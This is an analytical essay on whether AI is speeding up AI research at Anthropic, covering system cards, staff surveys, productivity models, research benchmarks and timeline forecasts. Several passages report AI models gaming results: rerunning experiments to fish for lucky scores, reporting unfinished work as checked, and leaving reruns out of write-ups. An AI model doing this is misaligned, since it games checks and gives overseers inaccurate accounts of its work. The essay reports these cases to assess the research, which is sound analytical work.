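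Suppose people alone would take 12 months to develop the next generation of models. If AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast, they need about nine months, and if it doubles the pace, they need six. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation has to help substantially more than the last, and the extra help has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Anthropic published its own estimate of AI's effect five weeks before the paper, in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

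### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic later defined as within a factor of five. A model can also cross it if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

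Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Hiring many more researchers or buying many more chips might improve its models faster, but wouldn't bring the company closer to the threshold. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough either. Anthropic expects a doubling of progress to take far more, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

The company set the threshold to detect an early stage of the feedback loop, so it's well below Amodei's powerful AI. To qualify as powerful AI, a model that replaced Anthropic's whole research staff would still have to outdo Nobel Prize winners in biology, engineering and other fields. A model could also double the pace of progress without fully replacing anyone. But if a model had crossed the threshold in 2026, that would be some of the best evidence for the acceleration Anthropic predicts.

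### What Anthropic recorded in April 2026

One of 18 Anthropic employees surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks. Anthropic did not talk the question through with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered both numbers, as it had with the previous model. The employees' main complaints were that the model was poor at managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its work, following instructions and judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

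One in 18 is about 6%. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the staff, which Anthropic doesn't say, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 27%.

In February, Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on an even smaller survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a group that small, and recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic does discuss that possibility at length in the Mythos Preview card.

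Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't replace researchers came from daily use, not the survey. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work, judged that the model wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In one of the few examples the company published, the model optimised some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it wrote a long technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking twice for a fact-check. Anthropic picked the examples from reports of problems, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

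Automated tests were no longer much help, because Mythos Preview had passed the highest human benchmarks on nearly all of them. Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then sounded more excited in public. A week before the 2028 paper, the company reported "early signs" that AI was speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. This doesn't contradict the system card, since AI can noticeably speed up research without doubling the pace of progress.

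### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Claude models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose at least 1.86 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before. If AI had caused all of that acceleration, the doubling would have been more or less complete. Anthropic gives four reasons to think AI hadn't caused all of it.

The most direct evidence is that Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that the older models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This evidence would be nearly conclusive if outsiders could check it, but the details are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It did give outside reviewers some more information.

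Anthropic also points out that the index lags. Earlier models helped to build Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's score could reflect only their contribution, and its own contribution would appear in the scores of later models. Redwood Research replies, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that this lag should make us uncertain about Mythos Preview rather than reassure us. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

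Another of Anthropic's reasons is that when it looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. These claims had circulated in the first weeks of internal use. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only the positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

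Finally, Anthropic argues that a large rise in staff productivity produces a much smaller rise in the pace of progress. This is the most contested of the four arguments and the only one for which the company gives numbers.

If Anthropic is right that people were responsible for the jump, Mythos Preview is not yet evidence for the feedback loop. The 2028 paper mentions the model and AI's help with research so close together that a reader could easily think AI's help produced the model.

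### From productivity to progress

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. A geometric mean gives less weight to a few enormous answers than an ordinary average does. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity gain, and 16 estimates for Opus 4.6 averaged about 2.5 times. The questions and samples differed, so these numbers can't reliably show how productivity gains changed over time.

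Even if 4 times is accurate, models don't improve four times as fast. Suppose that a project consists of five weeks of human work followed by five weeks of waiting for training runs. If people work four times as fast, their part takes a week and a quarter, and the project takes 6.25 weeks instead of ten:

10 / 6.25 = 1.6 times as fast

Even if their work took no time, the project would still last five weeks. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

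Anthropic estimated how strongly progress depends on researchers' output and arrived at an overall progress multiplier below 2. It thinks that doubling the pace through this channel would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times. It doesn't publish the calculation. Purely as an illustration, assume that progress rises as a fixed power k of the uplift:

40^k = 2, so k = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

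4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On this assumption, the reported uplift of 4 times would make AI progress about 30% faster.

### Redwood Research's objection

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks these numbers are inconsistent. It argues that if AI made employees 4 times as productive in everything they do, the pace of progress would already have nearly doubled, and that making them 40 times as productive would far more than double it.

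Its model has two parts. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. Progress in methods depends on people's speed raised to the power 0.55 and on computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same and people work L times as fast, then:

progress multiplier = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

An L of 4 gives about 1.75, and an L of about 5.3 is enough for a doubling. Redwood Research is unsure about the powers and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for people's speed. The table shows how much the result depends on this choice. The last column is less reliable because Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

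| Power for people's speed | Progress if people are 4 times as fast | Progress if people are 40 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.55 (best guess) | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 9.2 times |

With an exponent of 0.3, Redwood Research's formula comes close to Anthropic's claim. So Anthropic's estimate isn't absurd, but it implies that research depends much more on computing power than on people. With an exponent of 0.7, a fourfold uplift would already produce more than the doubling. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its reasoning. Redwood Research asks it to do so, or at least to let outsiders review the calculation privately.

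The other possibility is that the 4 measures something different from Redwood Research's L, which is the speed-up of the whole job, including meetings, thinking and deciding what to do next. L is 4 for an employee who would be equally happy with AI or with doing everything four times as fast without it. A person could report the same number because they now write a certain kind of program four times as fast, or because the company would need four times as many staff to do its current work without AI. Both are smaller gains than a fourfold speed-up of everything. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI makes Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast overall, which in its formula makes progress only about 18% faster.

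Redwood Research's post gives five years as the expected time until AI matches people in AI research. If the 4 were real, that would fall to about two and a half years, or late 2028 counting from the system card. Most of the change would come from learning that models were closer to the goal than expected, and only a little from faster progress afterwards.

### What the staff were measuring

In June, Anthropic gave more details in *When AI builds itself*. It had polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. This was probably the survey behind the figure in the system card. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents might not have carefully considered the biases in their estimates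 and METR had found that developers can overestimate such gains.

That poll is much better than one of 18 people. It also covers only projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, which removes a source of exaggeration that METR (2026) describes in its own survey of AI use. People with a fast AI do extra tasks that weren't worth the trouble before, so measures of speed overstate the value of the work. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but without AI nobody would have spent that long on them. The fixes cut a class of errors a thousandfold, so they had some value, but less than four years of an engineer's salary.

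Anthropic also has records of code output, which don't depend on employees' opinions of their own productivity. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The gains are smaller on measures closer to what matters for the forecast: 8 times for lines of code, about 4 times for self-reported output, and less than 2 times for progress.

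As the amount of code has grown, human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company now has Claude check proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Judgement is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time, against 51% for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

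Anthropic argues that AI doesn't need brilliant judgement to speed up progress. It says major new ideas come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if people had to choose every research direction, each could oversee far more work. That seems right, but people can oversee only so many experiments, and the company can run only as many as its chips allow. Anthropic reports that its employees already have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

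### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold since?

Anthropic's answer was still no in its June and September system cards. In the June card for Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, Anthropic wrote that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work but was "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress. AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering work rather than with research judgement.

Anthropic's public evidence came partly from the capability index, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. The system cards are nine weeks apart, so the gain works out to about 14 points a year, close to the old trend. Anthropic would have expected a larger gain if the feedback loop had started to compound. But this evidence can't rule out much, because nine weeks is a short time and the error ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely.

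The company also reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it declared a new release healthy after checking for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type piled up. These are small percentages, but a model working alone for weeks would make hundreds of such decisions with nobody there to catch its mistakes.

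METR tested an early version of the model and thought the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wanted more time and information to give a more confident answer.

By August, Anthropic still said it had not reached the relevant level, but it was less confident than before. Its risk report covering all its models described that level as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The company was also using a model internally that seemed to be more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic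 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The feedback loop depends on the best model a company has, whether or not it is released, so an assessment of released models can understate how far the loop has gone.

In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and said the model's effect on the speed of internal research was in line with current trends. METR's tests were consistent with this.

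METR later estimated that scores on the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which makes the answer less certain. If index points are a fair measure of progress, the overall pace had roughly doubled, and whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depended on how much of the increase AI had caused. Other causes, such as more compute and human ideas, would account for a factor of about 1.5 if AI multiplied the pace by 1.3, but only about 1.09 if AI multiplied it by 1.75. AI's help before October 2025 also counts toward the threshold, because Anthropic compares the present with a time before AI sped up research at all.

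A multiplier well below 2 could still affect the date. In the about 2.6 years from the paper's publication to the end of 2028, researchers would make 3.4 years' worth of progress at 1.3 times the unaided pace, and 4.6 years' worth at 1.75 times. But recent trends already include some of AI's help, so a forecaster who added the whole gain to a trend would count part of it twice.

### A company assessing itself

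Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's effects. It sells Claude to programmers, so it benefits from reports that its own engineers produce several times as much with it. Its case for urgent policy is also stronger if AI progress is about to accelerate. But if it announced that a model had crossed the threshold, it would face harder questions about its safeguards. An estimate of 4 times the productivity but less than 2 times the progress suits all these interests, though that doesn't make it wrong.

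Anthropic also withholds a lot. It publishes only some of its internal measures of acceleration because, it says, it can't be fully open about them "for competitive reasons". But it has disclosed several unflattering things, including its models' mistakes and its own falling confidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic reveals much that it doesn't have to, assuming it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

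The records are good evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by mid-2026, since the amount of code, the staff's estimates and the company's own judgement all indicate a speedup. They don't reliably show how large the speedup was. A better estimate would require an outsider to ask a large sample of employees a precisely worded question and then check the answers against work done with and without AI.

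## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

METR has twice compared work done with and without AI. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who picked 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't describe current models, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust staff surveys.

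METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true time saving was probably larger. An 18% saving makes a person about 1.2 times as fast, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for a later model.

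Trials like these measure how much AI helps a person. As the feedback loop tightens, it depends more on AI doing the research itself. In the second half of 2026, several groups tested whether AI can do that. Their results seem to conflict, since agents beat experts in two of the tests and did badly in the others.

### Research with a fixed goal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments, which is part of what researchers call "research taste". They wrote eight new tasks in AI development and keep the details secret so that models can't train on them. In an example task that they designed but didn't use, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of text from a messy pool of 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

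The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, had the same limits and the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt set the human standard.

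Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

If an expert needs 40 hours for a task and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

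The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, which is some of the best public evidence that AI is getting better at research faster than before. But the acceleration is only in how quickly models reach a given result. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace. Reaching good results sooner matters for the feedback loop because companies have a limited number of chips for experiments, but a country of geniuses would also have to get results that experts can't.

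The models also had a weakness that more chips won't fix. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods. Opus 5.5 beat these experts, but 40 hours on one chip may have left them little time to invent anything. The AI company Prime Intellect had a similar result when it gave agents a different training task with a fixed score. The models differed greatly in skill, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

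Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied a different kind of work with a fixed goal. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic. In the study, teams of five agents running on Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each attempt allowed about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

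For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't improve their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

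In a second, fairer comparison from the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no clear advantage. But people had already decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to the feedback loop. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model did a useful part of the work on a stronger one, though this work improved the stronger model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

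### Open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

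The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing servers and produced complete papers, and Kirgis and colleagues had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed because of poor judgement. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but chose one after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws in the drafts, many of which the human graders later raised too, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

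Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The experiments also had no human comparison group under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. But that researcher probably wouldn't have abandoned the best ideas on the first day. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

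*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test for Epoch AI with a goal that was easy to score but probably required a new idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip hours, and no internet access, to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

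GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved effectively nothing (2%, according to Epoch AI's full report). Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

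This is a harsh standard, because the human method was a known success. Many human attempts to invent a training method must fail too, and nobody knows how often a team of people with the same chips would have done better than 15%. But lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training and still couldn't match its results. Agents can evidently run experiments without help and still fail to get a difficult method to work.

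### Judging research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement without having the model run experiments. The model reads two proposals for AI safety research and chooses the better one, and is marked correct if experienced researchers preferred the same proposal. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most models did little better than guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Even Fable 5's result could be luck, since guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%.

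Researchers weren't naturally good at this either, agreeing only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals with one another. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion, and only pairs of proposals with very different scores. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right.

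Jaffe and Sherburn tested a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. They described 1,173 experiments to various models, asked them to predict the scores, and compared the predictions with the real scores. The predictions have improved steadily. Compared with guessing that the next score will equal the last one, the best models have removed about half of the avoidable error. On the current trend, they would remove 90% of it by October 2030, almost two years after the end of Anthropic's forecast period.

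### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The agents that beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers and the agents whose two papers were rejected all ran on Opus 4.8, so the table compares their tasks instead.

| Test | Could the AI see a reliable score as it worked? | Did it need a new idea? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Yes | No | Reached the best expert's results with less than half the computing |
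| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Beat the best human ideas |
| Owen and Bye | Yes | Probably | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No, only reviews by other AIs | Yes | Two rejections |
| *TASTE* | No | No | 60% agreement at best, against 77% for people |

A quick, reliable score makes up for a lot of poor judgement, because an agent that can test 150 methods can be wrong about most of them and still find one that works. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself whether an idea has really failed and whether the evidence is good enough, and a bad decision on the first day can waste the rest of the week.

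Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scores in four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall is statistically significant with so few tasks, and experts might have done worse without scores too. But this comparison uses the same models on the same problems, so it supports the explanation better than a comparison between separate studies.

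Being able to score their own progress isn't enough for AI agents when a task requires inventing something new. Owen and Bye's agents could do this and had 75 times as much compute as each attempt in TasteVal, but they mostly found variations on known ideas.

So carrying out research and judging it aren't completely separate skills. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, and Opus 5.5 does it better than the experts when each experiment gives a numerical result. AI is much weaker at deciding which question is worth pursuing, what would count as an answer, and when to start over. People still make most of those decisions. OpenAI's assessment of its models is compatible with this. In November it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In 2025 OpenAI had described that threshold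 as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

How much this weakness matters depends on where AI progress comes from. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents can already do a large part of the work. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, such as training models to reason at length, faster tuning between those ideas will help much less.

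### What would show that the loop is strong enough?

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated whether the improvement they measured could keep AI progress going by itself. They used an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make research effort about 17% more effective for progress in methods to sustain itself. From reported productivity gains, Cunningham and colleagues put the real effect at only about 9%. But they left out research taste. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes computing for experiments go about 16% further:

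2^(1/4.6) ≈ 1.16

With this added, and with AI doing all the research, the loop sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions. It doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending, which could easily happen at a company that runs huge numbers of them.

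Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call both calculations naive extrapolations. Both assume that progress on small, quickly scored tasks carries over to research at the leading companies. The simulation also assumes that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast, an assumption the results from *TASTE* don't support.

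Success on open-ended research would therefore be much better evidence than another doubling on TasteVal. Researchers could take the questions from 20 or more unpublished papers and give them to agents and human teams, with the same time and chips for each. Reviewers would grade the resulting papers without knowing who had produced them. If the agents' papers scored as well as the human teams' papers, with no person choosing the agents' direction or checking their results, AI could do the part of research it now does worst.

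That still wouldn't prove that the loop accelerates progress. To test whether it does, a company could develop two successors to the same model with equal computing power, one using only methods found by AI and the other only methods found by people. The AI-designed successor would have to be at least as capable as the other. It would then have to design a successor of its own that improved on it by more, or took less time to develop, than it had relative to its predecessor, and this pattern would have to continue for several generations. The models would also have to improve in the other fields that Amodei's definition covers. For the loop to produce AGI by Anthropic's date, the first such results would probably have to come in 2027, because each new generation of models takes months to train and test.

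## Expert forecasts and objections to the date

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that AI can build its own successor without human help at 30% by the end of 2027 and over 60% by the end of 2028. He gave these estimates in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), an issue of his personal newsletter, ten days before Anthropic published the 2028 paper, which has no such estimates. Clark relied mainly on public research and wasn't speaking for the company, but his numbers are a useful hint of what "expect" might mean at Anthropic.

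### What Clark is forecasting

Clark describes the event at the start of the essay as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and at the end as a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train" one. The first wording is easier to satisfy, because people might agree that a model could do this before any company let one try. He doesn't specify how much better the successor must be. He expects a demonstration with a model behind the frontier to be easier, and thinks one could come within a year or two.

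A country of geniuses could almost certainly build its successor, so powerful AI by the end of 2028 can't be much more likely than Clark's event. Powerful AI could be less likely, since a model that can build its successor might still be mediocre at biology and writing.

It is probably less likely, because the model might need time to get from one to the other. Clark's numbers leave about 30% for 2028 alone. Suppose that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028 in every case where AI can build its successor by the end of 2027, but in only half of the cases where that happens during 2028:

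30% + ½ × 30% = 45%

That would be too low for "expect" in its ordinary sense. Raising the half to three quarters gives 52.5%, which is just enough. So if Anthropic shares Clark's view, its forecast requires automated research to lead to powerful AI within months. Anthropic may be more confident than Clark.

### The benchmarks behind the 60%

Clark's case is that AI is made of software, AI can now write most software, and it is getting better at the particular jobs that AI researchers do. Besides the growth in METR's time horizons, he relies on these results:

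| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported problems in real software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning contests offline | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
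| PostTrainBench | Train small models further to raise their test scores | None given | 25% to 28% (April 2026), against 51% for people |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make the code that trains a small model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

On the speed test, a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. PostTrainBench has the toughest human comparison, because the human score comes from the released versions of the same models, which professional researchers trained. AI also did worst on this test, with about half the human score.

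Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the combined trend. That works well when the flaws differ, because they partly cancel out. But these five tests share a limitation, since a computer can score all of them. In the experiments on automated research, agents did best when they had a reliable score to aim at. Adding more tests of this kind wouldn't show whether AI can do the work without such a score.

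Like Anthropic, he answers that AI research mostly doesn't need brilliant ideas. Even an uncreative AI could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly. He is confident that AI can automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but is unsure how much of the research it can automate.

Clark's figure for 2027 is only 30% because of his doubts about AI's creativity. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a famously original move in the board game Go. No AI had produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since, which Clark counts as slight evidence against his view. His best examples from mathematics were also modest. A team tried a Google model on around 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which the team found mildly interesting. AI has since solved much more important problems in mathematics, so that part of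 the essay is already out of date.

If AI can't build its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people must fix with a new invention. Most forecasters would just move their prediction to 2029 or 2030, but Clark gives a chance of up to 40% that something important is missing.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), the AI researcher Herbie Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not research taste, creativity or the planning of a long research programme. But he also argues that software engineering as a whole demands more skill than AI research in the narrow sense. If he is right, AI research might be easier to automate than Clark's critics assume, except for deciding what to work on.

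Clark also notes that OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that a startup called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Well-funded teams will almost certainly try to automate it, but investors have funded many projects that failed.

### Forecasts from outside Anthropic

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. In late July 2026, its median date for the first "general AI system" was November 2030. For a "weakly general" system, an easier milestone, the median was September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029.

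*When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the rules for the harder question, which require a single system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test. The judges talk to it using text, images and audio, and try to expose it with difficult questions. This test measures something quite different from Amodei's definition. A system that solved a research problem in ten seconds would reveal that it was a machine, so it would have to hide its best abilities to pass. A system could also pass without genius-level ability in any field, because most people don't have that ability either.

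The median for general AI had been April 2033 in February, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. It then moved about two and a half years earlier in five months. A crowd that large shouldn't change its forecast so much unless it has learned something surprising, because users who could have foreseen the change should have given the earlier date in February.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

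In August the group added a method that is simple enough to do by hand. It starts with the *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

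Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's sources included the average answer of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Starting from 4 instead of 2 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.7 moves it to August 2028. Greenblatt's figure is for all AI research work, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The other two methods, which use METR's time horizons and the revenue of AI companies, gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The group also judged that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

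Three months later, the group was far more alarmed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The 1.7 figure is slightly below the doubling in Anthropic's safety rules.

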